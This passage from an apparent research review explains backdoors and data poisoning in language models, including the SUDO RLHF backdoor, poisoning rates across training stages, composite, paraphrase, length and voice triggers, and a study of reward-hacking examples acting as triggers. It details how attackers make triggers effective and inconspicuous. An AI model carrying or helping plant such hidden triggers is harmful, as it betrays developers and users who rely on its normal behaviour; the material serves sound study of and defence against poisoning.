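# How many backdoor triggers can implant one behaviour in a language model, and whether attackers can find them

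## Backdoors, triggers and data poisoning

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model show a chosen behaviour, called the target behaviour, when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model acts normally. The target behaviour might be answering a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse, switching from English to German, or producing gibberish. Attackers usually install backdoors by data poisoning, which means planting examples in the model's training data. Some authors call backdoors trojans.

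Many triggers resemble strange passwords, but *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a trigger can also be something already in the input, such as a name. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) adds writing styles and sentence structures to the list.

Ordinary training can install a backdoor. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. In the notation of Iwahana and colleagues, the clean data consist of pairs $(x, y)$, a prompt and a proper answer. The poisoned data consist of pairs $(g(x,t), y^*)$, where $g$ applies the trigger $t$ to a prompt and $y^*$ is the answer the attacker wants. The developer trains on both sets together, unaware of the poisoned one. The clean examples help the attacker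 because they teach the model to behave properly when the trigger is absent. Since the trigger distinguishes the two sets, the model learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, is the usual measure of an attacker's effort. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

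### Where poison can enter

Developers build a chat model in stages, and different people supply the data for each stage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and learning from human feedback among the places where a backdoor can get in.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. An attacker can publish documents and hope that the developer's crawler collects them, but controls only their wording and nothing that happens afterwards. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker in this position, who knew neither the model's design nor the rest of its training. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection, then put the models through clean versions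 of all the later stages to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another. Each prompt got 32 attempts and counted as a success if any one of them worked, so both figures favour the attacker. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, in that case to make models produce gibberish. After the later stages, the models still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts.

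Instruction tuning comes next. The developer trains the model on written pairs of requests and good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply this material, and that a dishonest person could be among them, though researchers know less about how practical this route is. Such a person controls both halves of an example, the request and the answer, which is the most direct control any of the stages offers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in an instruction-tuning set. The model then complied with over 90% of triggered harmful requests, and with almost none when the trigger was missing. (The 2% flatters the defender's side of the ledger, if anything. Only 4,500 of the 24,500 examples were refusals, so the poison came to 90 examples,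 or about 0.4% of the whole set.)

The last stage is preference tuning. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to score answers as the annotators would. The developer models the chance that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ as $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The chat model then writes its own answers and learns to raise their scores while staying close to the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that drops the reward model. It replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$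 is the probability the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

An attacker at this stage controls the prompts and preference labels but does not write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can change a model's behaviour for everybody if the developer trains it on users' upvotes and downvotes. Sanderson and colleagues observe that a newer method, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, has no preference labels to falsify.

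Poison from an early training stage has to survive the later ones, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor survived clean preference tuning almost intact. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference tuning of either kind cut the instruction-tuning backdoor's success to near zero. The results differ probably because the backdoors targeted different behaviours. Clean preference data on harmful requests teach the model to refuse, which is the behaviour the instruction-tuning backdoor had to overcome, but they have little effect on which command an agent types. Even so, the instruction-tuning backdoor had not entirely gone. On the smallest model, instruction-tuning poison alone gave 0% success after clean DPO, and poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone gave 92.8%, but poisoning 0.5% of the instruction-tuning data and 1% of the DPO data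 gave 100%.

### The SUDO backdoor

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator in an RLHF project. The annotator writes harmful prompts, which is part of the job because the developer needs them to teach the model to refuse. The annotator ends each prompt with a secret word, "SUDO", taken from the Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's powers, and then marks the more harmful of the two answers as the preferred one.

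They simulated the annotator on a public set of about 42,500 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected, adding the word to a random share of the prompts and swapping the verdicts. The attack has to work twice. First the reward model must learn to turn its scores upside down when it meets the word:

$$r(p, \text{safe}) > r(p, \text{harmful}), \qquad r(p + \text{SUDO}, \text{harmful}) > r(p + \text{SUDO}, \text{safe}).$$

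The reward model was easy to poison. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher about 73% of the time, whether or not the prompt contained "SUDO". With 212 poisoned comparisons, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this fell to 42.5% on prompts with "SUDO" but was still 74.5% on prompts without it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it fell to 28% on prompts with the word, so the reward model usually scored the more harmful answer higher.

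The chat model then had to learn the rule from the reward model, which was much harder. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when about 5% of the comparisons, or over 2,000, were false. The attacker can no longer mark anything in that phase, so the chat model has to produce harmful answers itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce them. Once the backdoor took hold, it was universal, meaning that the word lifted refusals even on topics that had never appeared in the training data.

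Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be more than a real attacker could manage, and they had also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both phases. Later results with DPO make that figure less reassuring. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, flipped labels in the same way on the same data, but trained with DPO and chose which examples to poison. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% chosen poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. Choosing the examples required scores from a model already trained on the clean data, and the most useful examples differed from one model to another, so an annotator hired to compare answers would have struggled to choose them.

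In 2023, Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned instruction tuning alone did not produce a universal backdoor, and they credited the reinforcement learning that followed with spreading the rule to new topics. But Sanderson and colleagues later got over 90% success on held-out harmful questions from instruction tuning alone. The two studies used different models and data, so the earlier result is best read as specific to its set-up.

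### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker searches for wording that gets past the refusals of an already trained model. A backdoor is implanted during training, so most of the effort comes before the model is released, and anyone who knows the trigger can then use it without searching. The terms are often confused because backdoors are often designed to make a model answer harmful requests, and many papers call these "jailbreak backdoors", but they are still backdoors because they are implanted during training.

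If a supposed trigger also works on a model that nobody has poisoned, it is a jailbreak, or the model just behaves badly anyway. Rando and Tramèr tested "SUDO" on an unpoisoned model and found that it made no difference to how harmful the answers were, so its effect came from the poisoning. Hu and colleagues tested both clean and poisoned models. The clean models never issued the attacker's command on triggered prompts, and the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger.

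### Attack success and its baseline

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behaviour appears:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}.$$

Studies define success differently. For harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success. Iwahana and colleagues do the same and detect refusals by keywords, so a rambling, useless reply can count as a success. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves.

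However a study counts successes, the success rate on triggered inputs means little without the rate on clean inputs. If a poisoned model answers 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 20% without it, the trigger adds 700 answers per 1,000 requests, not 900. Such a backdoor is also easy to notice, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger and sends ten harmful requests has roughly an 89% chance of seeing at least one answered ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). A backdoor with 70% success on triggered inputs and none on clean ones has the same 70-point gap, but the tester would see only refusals. A study therefore has to report both rates, not just the gap between them.

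It should also give the rate for the model before anyone poisoned it, since the 20% might have been there all along. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that runs many attacks under common conditions, supply all three. These are their figures for a backdoor with a single-word trigger, as percentages of harmful requests on which the attack counted as successful:

| Model | Unpoisoned, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
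|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1 | 35.4 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1 | 36.7 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5 | 57.9 | 89.8 |

The four attacks had different effects, although the last column makes them look equally successful. On Llama-2-13B, the backdoor turned refusal into compliance. Mistral already complied with most harmful requests before the attack, so the backdoor raised its compliance by only about five percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, the training also raised compliance without the trigger, from 21% to 35%, a side effect that can give an attack away.

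A backdoor's specificity is how rarely inputs other than the intended trigger activate it. The hardest cases are inputs that closely resemble the trigger, so Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. This accuracy stayed high in their experiments, so a model can evidently learn to respond to one string and ignore similar ones, at least the ones they tested.

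The choice of "SUDO" as the trigger was arbitrary. Rando and Tramèr poisoned further reward models with six other strings, including a single symbol, a jumble of characters, a row of question marks and a phrase describing the intended behaviour, and accuracy fell in much the same way each time. For a later competition, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) put five different strings into five chat models. This leaves open how many other strings would have worked.

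## What counts as a different trigger

"How many triggers?" can mean four different questions. The first is how many triggers an attacker could install with a separate training run for each, such as how many strings would have worked in place of "SUDO". The second is how many triggers the attacker could plant together in one model. The third is how many variants of a single planted trigger also work, and the fourth is how many inputs set off the backdoor although nobody planted them. Each question needs its own experiment, and their answers can differ greatly.

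### Four counts

An installable trigger is one that a model reliably learns to respond to at a stated poisoning rate. To count installable triggers, a researcher has to train a fresh model for every candidate, keep everything else the same, and see how many candidates pass a success threshold. This is expensive. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked at roughly the necessary scale in *ToxScreen*, training about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a matching clean model for each configuration. But they also varied the target behaviour, the poisoning rate and the model size, and used only five kinds of trigger, so the 800 models cover far fewer than 800 triggers.

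To test several triggers planted together, a researcher poisons one model with all of them and compares each trigger's success rate with its rate in a model poisoned with that trigger alone. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, did this with three two-word names, and each worked about as well with the others as alone. But each name took 150 poisoned examples, or 3% of the data, so the three together took 9%. An attacker who controlled only 3% would have had to split that among the three names.

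Triggers can also interfere with one another. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted up to ten triggers in image classifiers and found that some overwrote others, and that one trigger could activate another's backdoor. The number of strings that work alone is therefore a poor guide to how many would work together. A trigger that works when planted with others might also fail if planted alone, since its effect may come from another trigger's poisoned data.

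Counting variants requires a model that has met only one trigger in training. The researcher then tests altered forms of that trigger. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, ran such a test on image classifiers, and their measure would serve equally well for text. If $\text{ASR}_A$ is the success rate of the planted trigger and $\text{ASR}_F$ is the average success rate across a family of unseen variants, the trigger generalization gap is

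$$\text{TGG} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_F).$$

A small gap means that the variants work almost as well as the original on average, but it doesn't show how many of them work. A family rate of 90% could mean that every variant works on nine inputs in ten, or that nine variants in ten work on every input and the tenth never works. The number of installable triggers doesn't show how many work on a trained model either, because a model might be able to learn any of a million strings and yet, having learned one, respond only to that one. The high near-trigger accuracy in Souly and colleagues' experiments suggests that models can be nearly this selective.

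Unintended triggers are inputs that produce the target behaviour although the attacker did not plant or design them. To count them, researchers have to choose test inputs without regard to the planted trigger and also run those inputs on an unpoisoned model to rule out jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's vocabulary, inserted them one at a time into about 150 prompts, and measured how often each produced the target behaviour. Even a search of that size leaves other inputs untested, including the roughly 576 million ordered pairs of the same tokens. Similarly, testing every close variant of the planted trigger and finding that none works does not show whether unrelated strings would work.

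### Four tests of sameness

All of these counts depend on how we decide whether two inputs share a trigger. We could say they do if they contain the same string, express the same meaning, satisfy the same rule that the model has learned, or activate the backdoor through the same mechanism inside the model.

The string test is the easiest to apply, and a simple filter can do it. But an identical string can behave differently depending on where it appears. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, put the same trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 harmful questions. In one attack on a Llama 2 model, the trigger worked on 33 of the questions when placed at the start and 9 when placed at the end. They call the effect of position minimal, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. They also made ten altered triggers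 for each of three attacks, by splitting words at syllables or after a number of characters, and found that altered words could also produce harmful answers. The string test would count each working alteration as a separate trigger, although the attacker planted only one in each attack.

Hughes and colleagues planted several expressions for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", and then used "Joe Biden" as the trigger, although that exact phrase never appeared in the training data. The string test counts "Joe Biden" as a new trigger, even though it refers to the same person as the planted expressions. Someone might therefore prefer the meaning test, which counts it as the trigger the attacker planted.

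However, similarity in meaning is an unreliable test of whether two triggers are the same. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. A plain question about the title of the fourth book is on the same subject but would not set it off. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on "James Bond" alone and found that "James Bind" sometimes worked too. They attribute this to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, because two tokens can have similar embeddings without being synonyms. When they searched the embeddings for neighbours of "James Bond", they found pairs such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", which few readers would call the same name.

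Counting triggers by the rule the model learned avoids some of these problems. The researcher trains the model on only one of two forms and tests whether the other also works. This suits a style that thousands of sentences share, such as the Gen-Z slang used as one of the triggers in *ToxScreen*. By the string test, every slangy prompt would be a separate trigger. The prompts have no meaning in common either, since they ask for different things. A single learned rule, "respond to this style", would cover them all. The model might instead have learned a handful of common slang words, and testing it on slang that was absent from the poisoned training data would help to show which it learned.

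The rule a model learns can differ from the one the attacker intended. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as a trigger, so that any text of at least 90 tokens was meant to set off the backdoor. No string or meaning connects such texts. But short texts also set it off when the researchers spread out the position numbers that the model uses to track word order. The model had evidently learned to respond to how far apart its tokens were, which normally increases with length. Texts just short of the intended length sometimes worked too. A count based on the attacker's rule would miss both kinds of input.

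The blurring generally makes it hard to sort triggers into groups. Suppose a variant counts as the same trigger if it succeeds at least half as often as the planted one. A model trained on trigger A might respond to B often enough to qualify, and a model trained on B might respond to C often enough, while a model trained on A hardly responds to C. A and B would then count as the same trigger, and so would B and C, but A and C would not. The result may also depend on which trigger was planted, since a model trained on B might not respond to A even if a model trained on A responds to B.

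Hussain and colleagues define a related kind of equivalence in training. They call a piece of a trigger a partial trigger if the attacker can substitute it for the whole trigger in some of the poisoned examples and the whole trigger still works about as well in the finished model. This test uses only the whole trigger on the finished model, so a piece could pass it and still do little when a user types it alone.

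The mechanism test requires looking inside the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which one phrase makes English text continue in French and another makes it continue in German. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal onwards, and others tracked the output language. In the larger model, the French and German triggers shared some trigger-detecting features. In the smaller one, the features the researchers picked out for the two languages were separate.

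The result therefore depends on the model, and on whether one compares how the model recognises the triggers or how it produces the behaviour. In one comparison on the larger model, the best French and German features were equally good at distinguishing triggered prompts from others. But when the researchers activated such features artificially, they could at best make the model switch to French on 95% of ordinary prompts and to German on 7%, though the models had seen very little German.

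Triggers with different wording are also likely to share a final stage. Earlier work that Antoun and colleagues build on found that triggers that switch the model's language take over components it already uses to produce that language. Any two triggers for French would presumably end up in the same components. Comparing the final stage would then always give a count of one trigger per behaviour. For most purposes the learned rule is the more useful test, provided that the study states how often a variant must succeed to count.

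### Alternative and combined triggers

A trigger that needs two parts at once is another hard case. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) placed one ordinary word in the instruction and another in the text the instruction refers to. The backdoor was supposed to respond only when both words were present. The two words count as one trigger because neither is meant to work alone.

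A model does not learn this condition automatically. If all the poisoned examples contain both words, either word is enough to identify a poisoned example, and the model may respond to one by itself. The attacker would then have planted two triggers by accident. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues added examples with an incomplete trigger and a normal answer. With $n$ parts, each of which has a fixed place, there are

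$$2^n - 2$$

incomplete combinations, since every part is either present or absent and one leaves out the cases where all or none are present. For two parts that makes two. But words can turn up in the wrong place. Each of the two words can be absent, in the instruction or in the other text, which gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ arrangements. One is the trigger and one contains neither word, so seven remain that the model must learn to ignore, and the researchers built examples of all seven. In one test, the complete trigger then worked every time, and incomplete ones set off the backdoor in about 2% of cases at most. They assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, which makes it much easier to supply all these examples.

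Wen and colleagues had the same problem when they combined a word with a minimum length. The model tended to rely too much on the word and too little on the length, so they had to add more examples close to the length boundary. Finding out whether an attacker has made one combined trigger therefore requires testing each part separately on the finished model.

"Multi-trigger" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Sivapiromrat and colleagues use it for alternative triggers, any one of which is enough. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, define a multi-trigger attack as one that works only when all the triggers appear together. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, use the term for both, while *LoRAScan* (2026) distinguishes them, using the term "keys" when all of them must be present.

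The difference matters to a defender because a filter must block every one of ten alternative triggers, but it can stop a ten-part trigger by blocking any one part. Adding alternatives also makes accidental activation more likely, while adding parts makes it less likely. Suppose that each of two words appears in 1% of ordinary prompts, independently of the other. As alternative triggers, they would set off the backdoor in $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%, of prompts. As a combined trigger, they would do so in $0.01^2$, or one prompt in 10,000.

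### Counting a family of paraphrases

Prompt-specific triggers raise all these difficulties at once. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) trained a model to paraphrase each prompt so that the new wording itself is the trigger. During training, this generator scored higher if its paraphrase kept the original meaning, if a larger model could tell it from an ordinary prompt, and if a smaller model could not. Without the smaller model, the generator tended to insert the same string every time, so the whole family would have counted as a single trigger by any test.

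With both models in place, the paraphrases have no fixed phrase in common, so the string test counts each as a separate trigger. The meaning test is useless here, because a successful paraphrase means the same as the clean prompt, which should not set off the backdoor. By the learned rule, there may be only one trigger. The larger model learned to recognise the paraphrases as a group, so they must share something a model can detect, though it could be several clues rather than one. When the researchers retrained a poisoned model to ignore as many as 1,000 of the paraphrases, the backdoor survived much better than one with a fixed phrase did. A single simple rule covering all the paraphrases would probably have been easier to remove.

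Even the number of different strings is hard to work out from the figures such studies report. Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 paraphrases for each of 512 test prompts and reported the share that worked, 40–60% on average, separately from the share that were unique. Multiplying the two may not give the share that were both unique and working, because the paraphrases that worked may include more or fewer duplicates than the rest.

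The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. A generator produces 100 prompts. Of these, 50 succeed, and the 100 prompts contain 60 distinct strings, the rest being repeats. Multiplying would give 30 distinct working strings. But suppose that each string always works or always fails, and let $w$ be the number of distinct strings that work and $f$ the number that fail. Then

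$$w + f = 60, \qquad w \le 50, \qquad f \le 50.$$

The two limits hold because 50 successes cannot contain more than 50 distinct strings, and neither can 50 failures. Since $f$ is at most 50, $w$ is at least 10, and so

$$10 \le w \le 50.$$

The 50 successes could include as few as ten different strings or as many as 50. There would be ten if the generator repeated only paraphrases that work, and 50 if it repeated only ones that fail. The success rate and the uniqueness rate would be the same in both cases.

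Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a real trigger string may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The range of 10 to 50 still holds for strings that succeeded at least once, but the number that would succeed reliably could be anywhere from 0 to 50. To find that number, a researcher would have to remove the duplicates and then test each remaining string several times.

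If 25 paraphrases worked for each of 512 prompts, there would be 12,800 working strings, but an attacker with one request could use only 25 of them. A fixed trigger such as "SUDO" is a single string that the attacker can add to any of the 512 prompts.

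## What makes a trigger installable

Researchers have installed triggers as different as a single word, the length of a text and the sound of one person's voice. They have tested only a few examples of each kind, because each trigger needs its own training run. Any estimate of how many triggers are installable therefore has to combine small comparisons with an explanation of why models learn some cues and not others.

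### Words and phrases

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare triggers directly. Its trigger is a word in the model's earlier answer, so the attacker never types it. The attacker asks a harmless question whose natural answer contains the word "dormant", and then makes a harmful request. The backdoored model should comply if its earlier answer contains the word and refuse otherwise.

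Each model was trained on 1,000 conversations. At a stated poisoning rate of 5%, 50 of these showed the model using the trigger word in its first answer and then complying with a harmful request. Each of the 50 was paired with a conversation that had the same question and harmful request, but in which the first answer lacked the word and the model then refused. The attacker therefore wrote 100 of the 1,000 conversations, so 10% is the fairer figure to compare with other studies.

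At that setting, once the word had appeared, the Mistral and Gemma models complied with every harmful request, a Llama 2 model with 94% and DeepSeek-R1 with 84%. After an ordinary first exchange, all four refused at least 98% of harmful requests. The compliance rates come from few conversations, because the models often answered the opening question without using the word. The published rates imply about 37 usable conversations for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 for Gemma.

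Gemma also complied with about 17% of harmful requests when the opening question invited the trigger word but the answer did not contain it, compared with 1% after an ordinary exchange. Related words in those answers may have partly activated the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with "innate" and "recessive" in place of "dormant". The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, at stated poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%:

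| Model | "dormant" | "innate" | "recessive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94 / 95 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 97 / 99 |
| Mistral | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 88 |
| Gemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 77 / 96 | 73 / 93 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 / 96 / 88 | 100 / 98 / 100 | 95 / 89 / 98 |

Averaged over the twelve settings, the three words triggered the behaviour 96%, 98% and 93% of the time. Success rates dipped in some settings, but the dips do not follow the amount of poison. Gemma responded to "innate" every time at 5% poison but only 77% of the time at 10%, and extra poison should not weaken a backdoor. Differences of this size are therefore probably chance variation between training runs, and the three words look interchangeable. But all three are fairly uncommon English adjectives used in biology, so the test covers a narrow class of words.

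The researchers deliberately chose an uncommon word, "dormant". It appears in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three public collections of chatbot conversations, while "the" appears in 93% or more. They rejected very rare words such as "petrichor" because it is hard to get a model to write them without asking an odd question. This problem doesn't arise with triggers that the user types.

Typed triggers have a different drawback, a trade-off between being specific and going unnoticed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US TrojAI programme, found that random words made more specific triggers but that readers were more likely to notice them. Common phrases attracted less attention, but people also set off the backdoor by using them in ordinary text. The report gives no figures for either effect. Some of the programme's early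 triggers were also conspicuous because they appeared in the model's output. A model trained on poisoned data that often contained the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given "mercury".

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) had already noted that avoiding common words leaves an attacker with far fewer to choose from. It proposed triggers that combine two common words. $V$ words make $V(V-1)/2$ pairs, so 10,000 common words give about 50 million candidate triggers. The researchers would still have to show that a model can learn any given pair.

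### Length and voice

A trigger can be a property of the input, such as its length, as long as the model can detect it. In Wen and colleagues' main test of input length, a model sorted news stories into four topics, and the backdoor made it answer "World" when the input's length met a set rule. The rule was a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length, and each kind worked on more than 96% of triggered inputs in each of four small open models. An unpoisoned Gemma model gave the target answer on 25% of such inputs, as expected with four topics.

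The backdoor did little harm to ordinary performance on this task. With an exact-length trigger, Gemma's accuracy on other inputs was 91.0%, compared with 91.7% for an unpoisoned model. On a harder test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by about 5.6 percentage points. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%, and success levelled off near 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5%.

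Wen and colleagues also looked at why a model can learn such a rule. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using only that layer's activity. The classifiers did this easily in the early layers of both the clean and the backdoored model. By the final layers, the information about length had faded somewhat in the clean model but remained perfectly clear in the backdoored one. The clean model already had this information and lost some of it as it determined the topic, so the poisoned training only had to preserve it.

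Speech models can similarly learn to treat a speaker's identity as a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained transcription models to output a fixed phrase whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke. OpenAI's Whisper-medium output the phrase on 90% of recordings of her that were not in its training data, and on 1.7% of recordings of other people. Another model, Parakeet, output it on 97% of recordings of her and on none from the same set of other speakers. The researchers ran the training themselves, so the study has no poisoning rate to compare with those of other studies.

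Clean behaviour deteriorated more here than with length. Whisper's word error rate on one set of clean recordings roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had a 92% success rate but also produced the attacker's phrase on 19% of the clean recordings in that set. By success rate alone, the Qwen trigger was about as installable as the Whisper one, but the first few users would probably have noticed the backdoor.

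The same procedure worked less well for four other actors' voices, with Whisper's average success rate ranging from 50% to 68%. The number of installable voices therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. One of the five voices qualifies if a trigger must succeed at least 80% of the time, three qualify at 60%, and all five at 45%. Some of the difference between voices is noise, since the standard deviation for one actor was about 25 percentage points across three training runs.

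Installability also depends on the target behaviour. When Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not", the success rate was only 35%. Leaving out a preliminary phase that trained the model to distinguish speakers reduced this to 13%, but hardly affected success with the fixed phrase. Even without that phase, a simple classifier could identify the target's voice from the model's internal activity with about 98% accuracy. The cue was therefore available for both behaviours, but using it to edit a sentence was harder than using it to output a fixed phrase.

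### Meaning and style

There is less evidence on triggers based on meaning or style. The TrojAI teams tested no triggers that change the character of a whole text, as a colour filter changes a whole photograph. The ToxScreen benchmark includes a slang-style trigger, but attempts to install plain stylistic triggers through preference tuning have failed.

The most informative experiment on how a trigger's meaning matters concerns "inoculation prompting", a method intended to make training safer. Developers sometimes have to train on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task properly. In inoculation prompting, they put an instruction in front of these examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour. They hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński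 and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the instruction then acts as a trigger.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 970 examples. In 20% of them, an instruction to care only about passing the grading script came before an answer that gamed the task. The rest paired a normal instruction with the model's own ordinary answers. The researchers then asked the trained model general questions, and another model judged the answers. It rated 15.7% as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, with the grading instruction and 4.5% with the normal one. Before training, the rate with the grading instruction was 4.3%.

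An instruction that resembled the original raised the rate from 5.0% to 9.5%, even though it had never appeared in training and did not describe reward hacking. The model had therefore learned something broader than an exact string. These effects are weak compared with those of single words, and the researchers used each run's highest point during training, which makes the effects look somewhat stronger.

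Surprisingly, poisoning all 970 examples had a weaker effect than poisoning a fifth as many. With all 970 poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers under the grading instruction only 6.7% of the time.

### How clean data turn a cue into a trigger

Clarke and colleagues call this effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their main demonstration builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on its output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model, on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions in English.

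The student never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The added lists left the poison unchanged but reduced its share of the data from 100% to just under 5%. With a Gemma model, the same change raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

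Adding clean data also lengthens training, but a student trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to 0%.

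The effect does not require a teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. The model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael's general questions. The rate rose to 72% after they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, to the training data.

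They explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Let $u$ be the weight that the student gives to the task and $v$ the weight it gives to the trigger. There are $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones. If the clean examples involve exactly the same task, training amounts to making this sum as small as possible:

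$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (n_c+a)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

The poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger and carry the trait, so they push $u+v$ towards 1. The clean examples contain only the task and lack the trait, so they push $u$ towards 0. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the student's tendency to stay close to the original model. They act like $a$ extra examples with only the task and $c$ with only the trigger, all without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$. A name is a small part of a prompt, so the model has to change the name's weight a lot to match the effect of a smaller change to the task's weight, and training penalises large changes.

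Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\frac{u}{v} = \frac{c}{a+n_c}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}.$$

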